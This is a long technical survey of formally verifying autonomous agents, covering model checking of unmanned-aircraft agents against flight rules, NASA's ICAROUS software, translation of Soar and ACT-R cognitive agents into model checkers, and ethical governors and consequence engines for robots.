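In the 1997 study, modeling took twelve times as much work as checking, so the Ames researchers wrote Java PathFinder, a translator that turned Java programs into Spin's language. They chose Java partly because Lisp's future at NASA was in doubt. For the weekend experiment, they therefore first had to rewrite the Lisp fragment in Java by hand, but extracting a small enough model took only about two hours.

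They also began to automate abstraction. The event counter can grow without limit, which gives the program infinitely many states. In the weekend model, the counter ran from 0 to 2 and then returned to 0, but the researchers had no proof that this preserved every error. Their new tool replaced the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether two counters were equal, and used an automated logic checker to determine how each program step could change those facts. A person still had to choose useful facts. Later versions of Java PathFinder, including the one that AJPF extends, run Java programs without translating them.

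### Turning the Rules of the Air into formulas

Any software with concurrent tasks can have race conditions. The Liverpool researchers wanted to check the decisions an agent makes in place of a pilot, which are more specific to autonomy. They used Britain's Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words of regulations, as their standard.

Webster, Fisher and colleagues started with three rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). Aircraft that meet head-on must both turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must turn left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. They chose the first two rules partly because those two can conflict. They first wrote a simple controller for Spin, which checked each rule in milliseconds. They then wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which AJPF took minutes or hours to check.

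To test the method, they deliberately removed the agent's priority for avoiding collisions over navigation. The agent would then start turning right to avoid an aircraft, but turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the violation.

The researchers then gave the agent a reason to break a rule. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a pilot who turned right would increase the danger. The revised agent turns left in that case, so it no longer satisfies the original formula. The researchers replaced the formula with separate ones for an aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. Model checking cannot establish whether the exception is wise, so the researchers made that judgment, reasoning that a good pilot would do the same.

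Pilots call this kind of competence airmanship, and much of it is not in the regulations. For a larger study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues interviewed experts about it. They arrived at 23 properties, eight from the Rules of the Air and 15 from airmanship. The aircraft, VEC123, existed only as a virtual prototype in a flight simulator. Its agent took it from the airport ramp through takeoff, cruise and landing, and repeatedly polled seven subsystems, including air traffic control, fuel and navigation.

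The table gives four of the properties in simplified form.

| Requirement | Formula | Assumption about the rest of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | □(B intruder → ◇B emergency_avoid) | The route planner then steers right, around the other aircraft |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance) | The planner offers only routes that have clearance |
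| Pay attention to fuel | □◇B polled(fuel) | The fuel subsystem reports new readings when polled |
| Change route if airspace closes | □(B closure_notice → ◇B diverted) | The notice is genuine and the new route is valid |

The combination □◇ means that something keeps happening, however long the run lasts.

The first formula requires only that the agent enter its emergency-avoidance phase, not that it turn right. The researchers assumed that the planner and the flight controls would then produce the turn. The formula also sets no deadline, because ◇ allows any delay. Webster and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a rule that an aircraft must leave the landing area as soon as possible, and suggest using model checkers that can handle real time.

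The total of 23 also overstates the variety. The rules on head-on encounters, the commander's duty to avoid collisions and flying dangerously close all became the same formula, because the agent responds to all three in the same way. Other properties state what a pilot would take for granted, such as that the agent must stop trying to complete a mission once it is complete.

### The 500-foot rule

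A low-flying rule forbids aircraft to fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The researchers also used this as the minimum distance between aircraft. Their first version of the rule said that if the detection sensor warns of a breach while the aircraft is flying, the agent will eventually start emergency avoidance. This checks the agent's response to a warning but cannot show that the aircraft stays 500 feet away, because the model contains no distances.

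To check the distance, the researchers built a simple physical model with positions, headings and speeds. A single intruder flies straight at the aircraft at the same height. When it comes within 20,000 feet, the sensor alerts the agent, which turns right and later returns to its route. The property was:

□¬B separation_unsafe

The model adds this belief whenever the distance falls below 500 feet, so the agent cannot satisfy the formula through ignorance.

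Fixing the sensor's range left only one run to examine, which is close to an ordinary test. The researchers therefore had AJPF try every range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-meter steps, roughly a thousand cases, and the property held in all of them.

They then compared the model with the flight simulator, which represented the aircraft's motion in much more detail. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 in the simulator. The model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. When the researchers added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's figure fell to 929 feet, and the property still held for every range. The model still overstated the separation by 109 feet, which is an error in the unsafe direction, but 820 feet is well above the limit.

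The physical model made it possible to check a numerical value, but it covers only one intruder, one direction of approach and a cut-down version of the agent. The earlier method supplies the agent with every possible warning, whatever the cause. Webster and colleagues note that a detailed model might never produce a particular warning, in which case the checker would never examine the agent's response to it. They recommend using models at several levels of detail.

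### The property that failed

Most of the properties held when the researchers first checked them, but some did not. The failure they describe in detail concerned fuel. Whenever the agent has a belief about its fuel level, it should eventually delete that belief:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the report number. If the agent keeps an old reading, it will have two fuel levels after the next report and might use the wrong one to approve a route that it does not have enough fuel to fly.

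AJPF reported a violation after less than six minutes and 28 states. The researchers ran it again with detailed output and found the agent parked at Sumburgh airport at the end of its mission, still believing a fuel report of 200 liters. They first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but those deleted the belief correctly. Reading further, they found that the agent received a fuel report at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two. The deletion was missing from the preparations for taxiing before takeoff. They added it to one plan and ran the check again, which took almost two hours and found no violation.

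Flight simulation had not exposed this error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. A tester might have found it by running a mission in which fuel was short just before landing, but would have had to think of that case first. The model checker needed only the general rule about deleting old beliefs. Like the gaps in the satellite agent's plans, this was a real mistake that testing had missed, whereas the 2011 error had been planted.

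### What a certifier could use

According to Webster and colleagues, manufacturers want regulations before they invest in autonomous aircraft, while regulators hesitate to write them without aircraft to study. The researchers proposed virtual prototypes as a partial solution. A certifier could trace a rule to a formula, see which version of the agent satisfied it, and read the assumptions about the other components. The agent that AJPF checked also flew in the simulator.

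But the study's results cover only the agent's decisions, and a certifier has to approve the whole aircraft. The researchers assumed that the sensors were accurate and that the planner and flight controls worked, so a manufacturer would need separate evidence for each. They also assumed throughout that a remote pilot could take over. Someone would still have to qualify AJPF as a reliable tool and show that the formulas capture the rules. If the real aircraft ran an agent rewritten in another language, the results might not apply to it. The researchers had described their 2011 result as "one piece of evidence" toward certification, and the same description fits the larger study. Its firmest contribution is showing that some pilots' rules are precise enough to check and that the check can find mistakes in an agent's plans.

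### NASA's ICAROUS software

More recent work at NASA applied model checking to ICAROUS, prototype autonomy software for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had not written it as a BDI agent. ICAROUS combines separate modules for tasks such as avoiding traffic and staying out of forbidden areas. A module called Cognition makes the high-level decisions. It contains a set of handlers, each with its own trigger condition, and runs the triggered handler with the highest priority.

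One handler was supposed to start the flight plan after takeoff, but it never ran, and the developers had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, used Spin to find out why. They modeled Cognition, the guidance module and the simulation software that drives them, and went through four versions:

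1. The first version looped forever after takeoff. The handler was waiting for the mission's status to change to "flight", and no code ever changed it.
2. Once they added that step, the handler ran, but it restarted repeatedly and set the same flight plan each time.
3. They made it set the plan once and then stay active. When the landing handler took over, however, Cognition marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its shutdown code.
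4. They made Cognition run the shutdown code first, and the model then satisfied the requirements.

Each correction exposed the next error, which may explain why the developers had settled for a manual start. Humphrey and Muñoz made the changes in an experimental copy of the real software and removed the manual start. This copy passed 43 of the 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic-monitoring module, which they had not modeled, so their solution was not yet complete.

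The flight plan also had a fixed length, and Spin could not finish checking a formula that listed all its waypoints in order. As in 1997, the researchers wrote the model by hand, this time from a mixture of C++, Python and Cython. They modeled only the version of the software used for fast simulation, which runs in a single thread. On board an aircraft, the modules run in separate threads and exchange messages, and the order in which they run occasionally makes an integration test fail. Humphrey and Muñoz chose Spin with the multithreaded version in mind but left it for later work.

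## Translating Soar and ACT-R agents into models that can be checked

Humphrey and Muñoz wrote their Spin model by hand, as the Remote Agent researchers had in 1997. Researchers with cognitive architectures tried to automate this step. A Soar or ACT-R agent is already a set of if-then rules, and a model checker's input is largely conditional transitions, so a program can do much of the translation. It is harder to reproduce how the architecture chooses among its rules and adds new ones.

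### How a Soar agent decides

Soar stores its working memory as a graph of objects and their properties. It fires every production rule (if-then rule) whose conditions match and makes its choice afterwards, whereas a Gwendolen interpreter picks one applicable plan.

Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues, in *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, describe the cycle in five phases:

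1. **Input.** New sensor data enter working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** Rules fire in waves until no more of them match. Some propose operators, which are candidate actions. Others add preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another or that a third is prohibited.
3. **Decision.** A fixed procedure works through the preferences and selects one operator.
4. **Application.** Further rules carry out the operator by changing working memory.
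5. **Output.** Soar sends any resulting commands to the outside world.

Sometimes the preferences don't determine which action to take. Neogi and colleagues programmed a drone with procedures for losing its radio link. One, for populated and lightly populated areas, was to wait one minute and then return to base. Another, for lightly populated areas only, was to wait eight minutes before returning. Both applied over a lightly populated area, and no preference ranked one above the other.

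When Soar cannot choose between operators, it reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to settle the choice, and applies more rules there. Once it has an answer, chunking turns the reasoning into a new rule, so the same situation causes no impasse next time. The drone agent added timers of two and four minutes, and one rule it learned amounts to preferring an operator with a two-minute timer over one with a four-minute timer when both are available.

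Soar also has reinforcement learning, which adjusts the scores of operators instead of writing rules. After a reward or penalty, Soar raises or lowers the scores of the operators that led to it, making Soar more or less likely to select them again.

Agents built this way could be very large. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes the best-known one, TacAir-Soar, which simulated military pilots. It could fly most US military fixed-wing missions, coordinate with people and accept new orders in the air. In the Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft. Cognitive models of even a single task can have thousands of rules, while the first Soar copilot that researchers translated for a model checker had 15. Developers of cognitive models have relied on testing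 to validate them.

### From rules to transitions

Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents*, wrote a translator from Soar to Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks). An overlapping team then wrote one for nuXmv, a model checker that also accepts integers and real numbers without fixed limits. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, illustrate the second translator with a takeoff rule. In plain words:

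```
if    the state is named takeoff
and   its flight mode is vertical
and   the throttle reading is below 0.9
then  propose the operator takeoff
```

The translator first finds every working-memory element that the rules mention and gives each one a variable. The throttle reading is several links deep in the graph, under input, flight data and throttle, and it becomes a single variable, `state_io_throttle`. Soar does not declare types, so the translator has to infer from all the rules whether a variable is a number or a symbol, and which symbols it can take. It then joins the rule's conditions into a guard, and turns the rule's action into a new value for a variable. Simplified, the takeoff rule becomes:

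```
guard:          phase is "run"
                and name is "takeoff"
                and mode is "vertical"
                and state_io_throttle < 0.9

next operator:  takeoff, if the guard holds
                otherwise, the same as before
```

The translator also generates a control loop that imitates Soar's cycle by setting the phase and alternating between selecting an operator and applying it.

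In the Uppaal version, each rule becomes a separate automaton with two locations, Start and Run, and the rule's guard is on the edge between them. A scheduler signals the automata to fire, checks whether the agent has reached its goal, and signals again if it hasn't.

The 2018 agent was a copilot for takeoffs in which an engine might fail. Uppaal confirmed that the copilot responded correctly to a decision to abandon the takeoff, but it stopped with an out-of-range error on the model of a normal takeoff. The error came from a counter with no upper limit. Soar treats a cycle with no change as an impasse, so the programmers had added the counter to keep something changing while the copilot waited for new data. In flight simulation, some event had always arrived before the counter overflowed.

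### ACT-R as timed automata

ACT-R also runs on production rules, but as *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) points out, it chooses among them differently. Separate modules handle goals, memory, vision and movement. Each has buffers that hold one item at a time, and the rules can match only what is in the buffers. ACT-R calls these items "chunks", but they are unrelated to Soar's chunking. One rule fires at a time, usually after a delay of 50 milliseconds. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, explain that each rule has a numerical utility, based on its past success, which decides which of several matching rules fires, and that each fact has a numerical activation, which rises with recent and frequent use and affects which fact the memory module retrieves and how long that takes.

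Psychologists who test theories with ACT-R have their own reason to want correct programs. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski note in *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* that forgetting a condition in one rule could lead researchers to accept a false theory, because the model's predictions could match the experimental data when the theory's would not.

The translation uses one timed automaton for every rule, one for every fact in memory, and a few for the modules. At each cycle, the automaton for rule selection signals all the rule automata, and those whose conditions hold mark themselves as enabled. Uppaal then explores every possible choice among them. It checked an addition model with 1,000 rules in 12 seconds, and took about 0.15 seconds to show that a published model of spatial reasoning, with about 40 rules, could never get stuck partway through its task.

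These times are much shorter than AJPF's on BDI agents, but the problems were easier. The addition model starts with two numbers and counts, and no sensor reading can interrupt it, so the number of states grew only in proportion to the length of the sum. Langenfeld and colleagues also translated the rules by hand and left out activation, which meant assuming a perfect memory.

### A copilot for air taxis

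The 2021 study concerned urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights within cities. The researchers wrote a Soar copilot for a tilt-rotor aircraft and flew it in the X-Plane flight simulator. In one of two scenarios, tall buildings interfere with GPS. The aircraft also estimates its position with a lidar and an inertial measurement unit, and the copilot counts a sensor as reliable if its position estimate is close to that of at least one other sensor. If the GPS estimate is not close to either of the others, the copilot alerts the pilot, who can accept or reject the diagnosis. In the other scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the copilot proposes alternatives.

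The pilot has the final say, so a requirement was that the sensor in use should not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a tool called AGREE to prove this in a model of the whole team, where each member has a contract. The pilot must answer every alert with "agree" or "disagree", and the copilot must keep the current sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable one is available. The requirement follows directly from the copilot's contract. AGREE also proved eight other properties. One of them allows an unreliable sensor to stay in use only if the pilot has disagreed, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

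These proofs assume that the pilot and the copilot keep to their contracts. Nobody can verify a pilot, although a display can help, for example by graying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft is not landing. For the copilot, the researchers translated the Soar rules and ran 50 queries in nuXmv. The query for the sensor contract was, in simplified form:

(new_sensor = none) U (pilot = agree ∧ sensor_fault)

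The symbol U means "until", so the formula means that the copilot selects no new sensor until it has found a fault and the pilot agrees. nuXmv verified the formula, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not match the contract exactly. Under the usual definition of U, the condition after "until" must eventually come true, so the formula can hold only if the pilot eventually agrees in every run of the model. It also does not cover any later change of sensor. Verification of the case where the pilot keeps disagreeing therefore depends mainly on the AGREE proof and on the Soar agent meeting its contract.

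The contract requires a reliable replacement sensor, but the Soar agent never checked that the new sensor was reliable before recommending a switch. The researchers noticed this while working out how to express the contract in nuXmv.

It was one of nine errors they reported, five of them in the design of the agent. Another was that the agent had no rule for the pilot's answer to an alert, because other software had been handling it. One pair of conditions covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum of 1.0. The agent also failed to clear its "abort landing" flag after handling an aborted landing. Of the other four errors, two were in the contracts and two were in the translation.

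The nuXmv model included a simple description of the aircraft's behavior, such as how throttle affects altitude. Without it, the checker produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and others in which a sensor failed and recovered before the copilot could diagnose the failure. The first kind is physically absurd, but a real sensor might well fail and recover that quickly, so a developer should be careful about excluding the second kind.

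### Whether the translation preserves behavior

A proof about the translated model is useful only if the Soar agent behaves in the same way. In one of the two translation errors in the copilot study, the translator declared some variables as integers when the rules used them as real numbers. The researchers found that a wrong declaration of this kind made nuXmv "prove" properties that should have failed. They noticed because the proofs came too easily, so a subtler error might have gone undetected.

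The translators also simplify how Soar chooses operators. The 2018 version supported two of Soar's twelve kinds of preference. The 2021 version has two levels of priority and puts operators with priority at the top of the list of possible next operators. If two operators at the same level apply, the model takes whichever comes first, whereas Soar would reach an impasse and start to reason about them unless a preference marks them as interchangeable. The copilot's rules may never have produced such a tie, but an agent that depends on impasses would need a more faithful translation. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge, Carvalho and Davis, lists other difficulties, including Soar variables that get values only at run time.

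Gall and Frühwirth defined ACT-R's behavior mathematically and translated its rules into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language that already had tools for formal analysis. Unlike the Soar translators, they also proved their translation correct. It is sound and complete, which means that every step of the translated program corresponds to a step of the ACT-R model, and vice versa.

This answers the objection, but only in part. The definition leaves out timing, utility and activation, so the theorem covers which rules can fire but not which one will. ACT-R also had no official mathematical definition, and its implementations differ in technical details. The theorem therefore connects the translation to Gall and Frühwirth's account of ACT-R, and someone still has to show that a given implementation matches it.

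Since 2017, Laird and others have developed a common model of cognition, which describes the structure that architectures such as Soar and ACT-R share. Soar's *Publications* page lists a 2025 paper by Ganeriwala, Matsumuro, Ritter and Bhattacharyya on enabling formal verification within that model. In principle, researchers could define a translation for the shared structure and prove the translation correct only once. They would still have to add the features that differ, such as Soar's impasses and ACT-R's activation, which existing translations handle least well.

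### When the agent learns a new rule

A rule added by chunking can invalidate an earlier proof, because it may change which operator the agent selects in a situation the checker had already verified.

Neogi and colleagues responded by checking the drone agent again, this time with its learned rules. They added a requirement that learned rules must resolve any tie between operators, and split it into two queries, which took Uppaal about 1 second and 21 seconds on a laptop. They conclude that the approach scales, but this check covered only one small agent. The new requirement ensures that a learned rule breaks the tie, but not that it does so safely. The safety limit in this case was that the drone must not fly over a populated area for more than a minute without a link. The closest requirement they report is an older one, that the agent orders the drone to turn back in an emergency, such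 as when the one-minute timer runs out over a populated area.

A second approach is to restrict what the agent can learn. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extended the air-taxi copilot to learn when a pilot wants to hear about sensor errors. The paper divides the errors into four ranges. The copilot never gives an alert in the lowest range and always gives one in the highest. It uses reinforcement learning only in the two middle ranges, with a reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a penalty when the pilot rejects it.

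Their AGREE model includes the boundaries between the ranges but not the learning algorithm. Its guarantees for the lowest and highest ranges therefore hold whatever the copilot learns, provided that the Soar program respects the boundaries. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the same project's team proved each requirement again after adding a learning function. This approach limits the copilot to learning only whether to warn about moderate errors in each of three sensors. A scripted pilot supplied all the feedback in training.

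Ganeriwala and colleagues also used the model to check what would happen if the pilot did not answer an alert. The checker returned a two-step counterexample in which an unreliable sensor stayed in use although a reliable one was available. They let the Soar agent switch sensors by itself if the pilot had not answered after five seconds, but only for errors in the highest range. This would not have prevented the counterexample, because its errors were in the middle ranges.

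Reinforcement learning also introduces chance, because Soar can select operators at random, with probabilities that depend on their learned scores. A translator from Soar to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, followed in 2026, according to Soar's list.

In their poster, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge, Carvalho and Davis propose a stricter procedure. The agent learns offline, and the developers verify the new rules before the agent in service receives them. This keeps unverified rules out of the aircraft. But an agent can't use what it learns from an unfamiliar emergency until after the flight, and the ability to adapt on the spot was one of the reasons for choosing a learning architecture.

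## Ethical governors: software that vetoes a robot's proposed action

An ethical governor is a component that checks each action a robot's decision-maker proposes and blocks any that break the governor's coded rules before they reach the motors and other actuators. Engineers can use it in addition to checking an agent's rules before the agent goes into service, and it can check an action whatever produced it. Researchers have since put similar checks around learned controllers, where they are called shields, and around language-model agents.

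The ethical governor came from military robotics. In 2009 Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built a prototype meant to keep an armed robot within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, a military's more specific directives on when its forces may fight. The name comes from the mechanical governor that kept a steam engine within set limits.

### How the governor decides

The governor's rules are of two types. Prohibitions describe situations in which force is forbidden, and obligations describe situations in which the mission requires it. Prohibitions from the laws of war are in a long-term store, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Rules for the current mission are in a short-term store. When the robot's controller proposes to use lethal force, the governor works through these steps:

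1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It retrieves the active rules from both stores.
3. It compares the prohibitions with the assertions. If any prohibition applies, it suppresses the action.
4. It compares the obligations with the assertions. If no obligation applies, it suppresses the action.
5. It searches for a way to carry out the action that breaks no prohibition and keeps the expected harm in proportion to the target's military importance. If it finds none, it suppresses the action.
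6. Otherwise, it lets the action through.

The default is therefore not to fire. An attack that no law forbids still fails at step 4 unless the mission's orders call for it. When the governor suppresses an action, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports the rule responsible so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

In one of the group's simulated scenarios, an unmanned aircraft detects enemy soldiers at a funeral. They are in a cemetery, inside a zone where the mission permits attacks. For the demonstration, the researchers had set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so it proposed one here. The governor generated assertions that the target was identified, was a gathering of soldiers, was inside the permitted zone and was close to a cultural landmark. One of the stored prohibitions, in plain words, was:

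target identified AND target close to a cultural landmark

Both parts were true, so the governor suppressed the attack at step 3 and never reached the obligations.

A second scenario tested the later steps. An enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and an obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected options that would have damaged either building, then found one that spared both. It permitted that attack even though people in the taxi might have died. The attack was permissible in the sense that it fell within the coded limits, and somebody had to decide in advance how much harm those limits would allow.

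The whole procedure depends on the assertions from step 1. Arkin's group called it a major assumption that the robot could identify targets accurately, with a known degree of uncertainty, in the confusion of battle. If the robot misidentifies a mourner as a soldier, the governor will apply its rules correctly to a false description. The group had not settled on a method for weighing evidence about a target's identity. It demonstrated the prototype only in simulation and did not prove that the governor would suppress every action its rules prohibit.

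Arkin later reused the design outside the military. In a United Nations disarmament office paper on autonomous weapons (UNODA, 2017), Arkin describes a governor for a small humanoid robot that assists people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. The robot uses rules from occupational therapy manuals to intervene when relations between a patient and a caregiver go beyond acceptable bounds.

### Simulating each action before choosing

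A component that can only veto cannot initiate an action. If a person is walking toward a hole and the robot's controller proposes to stand still, vetoing that proposal will not rescue them. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted a robot that would intervene, so it gave the robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) calls this a consequence engine. It simulates each available action to predict what will happen to the robot and to any person nearby, then scores the danger to each.

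In one example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot concerned only with its own safety would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues used this rule instead:

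```
if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does:
    choose an action that is safe for the robot
otherwise:
    choose the action that is least dangerous for the human
```

The human's scores differ, so the second part applies and the robot turns right. It bumps into the human, which is better than letting the human fall. The researchers note the resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. They do not suggest that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical.

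They tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimeters with a virtual hole 60 centimeters square. An overhead tracking system gave the robot the position of everything in the arena. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead. A second e-puck, without an engine, stood in for the human. It could not detect the hole but steered away from anything in its path, so the first robot could keep it out of the hole by moving in front of it. For these runs, the researchers replaced the simple danger scores with a weighted formula that also favored moves toward the robot's goal.

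They ran three trials:

- **Robot alone.** It avoided the hole and reached its goal every time.
- **One "human".** The robot left its route, diverted the other e-puck and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run.
- **Two "humans" heading for the hole at once.** In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The 14 failures are the most informative result, because the robot had time to save at least one e-puck. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains that the robot would start toward one e-puck, detect the danger to the other and change direction, until it was too late to reach either. The team deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because it thought ethicists should write one. The successes depended on small differences in starting position and timing, which sometimes made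 one e-puck appear to be in danger first.

The e-puck's controller stored no intentions, so it reconsidered everything twice a second. Bratman's account of intention, on which BDI agents are based, suggests that an agent should instead adopt the goal of saving one person and drop it only for a strong reason. Such an agent would have lost less time. This approach would not determine whom to save, but choosing either person would have been better than switching between them.

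The Bristol group then built the predictor and the rules into a separate "ethical layer" that could be added to an existing controller. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which a humanoid robot with this layer protected a second humanoid robot, which again represented a person.

### Verifying the choice of the least bad plan

A governor's decisions come from explicit rules, as a BDI agent's do, so the Liverpool group could examine them with its model checker, AJPF.

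In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, their first study of the subject, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built the ethical check into the agent. They assumed that an unmanned aircraft's ordinary plans were acceptable because they had already verified them against the Rules of the Air. When no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried one and it is not working, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might breach. The programmer ranks these concerns, with higher numbers for graver breaches.

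In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for takeoff. The planner offers three routes.

| Route | What it puts at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Left, off the runway | The aircraft itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Right, off the runway | The aircraft itself (1), a member of the airport staff (3) |
| Straight on | A manned aircraft crossing ahead (4) |

The agent compares the gravest breach on each route and turns left. If two plans tie on the gravest breach, it prefers the plan with fewer breaches of that rank. A plan that puts even one person at risk therefore ranks below a plan that only breaks lights, however many it breaks.

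The group then verified agents of this kind. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agent executes the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". It never carries out a plan it believes to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and if every plan breaches some ethical principle, it picks the least unethical.

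This takes the ranking, the list of plans and the planner's labels as given. The researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for the examples in the earlier paper. One of that paper's program listings shows how much depends on the ranking, because it gives the ranks for the brake failure in reverse order, apparently by mistake. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue toward the manned aircraft and still be choosing the most ethical plan according to its policy.

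### Verifying the consequence engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then combined the two groups' work in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), rebuilding the consequence engine in a form that AJPF could check. To keep the model finite, they replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the center. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole at each step.

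AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because they sometimes did. In some positions the hole was between the robot and a human, and the robot could not get there in a straight line without falling in itself. The researchers therefore checked a weaker property, which in simplified form is:

□((B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1)) → □¬B in_hole(h1))

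AJPF proved that if the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it will never believe that human 1 has fallen into the hole. AJPF then proved the same for human 2.

Both properties held because the robot on this grid never had to choose which of two people to save, a choice that would have left the other at risk. Whenever both humans moved toward the hole together, the hole blocked the robot's path to human 2. The researchers attribute this to the layout and to the robot always making the same first move, so little can be concluded from the proof about dilemmas in general. They also exported the model to PRISM, the probabilistic checker, which calculated that human 1 never fell in and that human 2 fell in 71.9% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the physical robots had behaved very differently, since the grid was a much cruder environment.

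The researchers obtained a more general result by checking the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, and for each one the environment returned any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. AJPF checked all 65,536 combinations. It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It also proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if each alternative would put the robot there too or would harm the human.

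These results show that the engine applies its priorities correctly to whatever its simulator predicts. Dennis and colleagues list several limitations. The engine ranked all harm to humans above all harm to robots, so it could not slightly inconvenience a person to save a robot from destruction. It judged an outcome equally bad in every context. It also looked only one action ahead, so it might choose a harmless action that left only harmful ones to choose from next.

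### A verified module on a working robot

In both studies, the researchers had checked software written for the purpose, not the code that ran on a robot. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues came closer to checking the robot's own code in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote a library for BDI-style rules in Python, a language roboticists already use, and a program that automatically converts those rules into a form AJPF can check. Their ethical layer simulates the tasks that the robot's controller suggests. If all of them would leave a person too close to danger, the layer generates extra tasks in which the robot would intercept the person. It also logs its beliefs, comparisons and choices so that investigators can read them after an accident.

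They used Asimov's three laws as test rules, in order of priority: protect humans, obey orders, protect yourself. They chose the laws because they are familiar and simple, but say they would not make a viable code of ethics. Two Nao humanoid robots, one playing the human, moved around an arena containing a dangerous object and a safe one. In one experiment, the "human" ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object, then walked toward it too. The robot first stopped the "human" by intercepting it, then obeyed the order at its own risk. The paper describes a single representative run for each of its five experiments. The robot walked about twice as fast as the "human", which made interception easier.

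The researchers then proved three properties, one for each law. Suppose that the module selects task 1 when task 2 is also available:

- Task 2 would not have been significantly safer for the human.
- If task 2 would have followed the human's order better, it would have put the human in more danger.
- If task 2 would have been safer for the robot, it would have been worse for the human or for carrying out the order.

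With two tasks to compare, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute, but with three tasks, the researchers stopped the check after a week without a result. They also tried to prove that the module always selects something, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The environment could return circular comparisons, in which task 1 is better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The module then selects nothing because no task is the best.

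The researchers gave informal proofs that real distances do not produce such circles. They excluded circular comparisons from the environment, and all four properties then held. The three-task model had 1,708,076 states, and each law took 64 to 76 hours to prove. They considered three tasks enough because the layer generates three extra ones. But in the rescue experiments the robot compared five tasks: the two objects and three interception points. The same pairwise rules apply to any number of tasks, so the result probably extends to five, but nobody checked that case.

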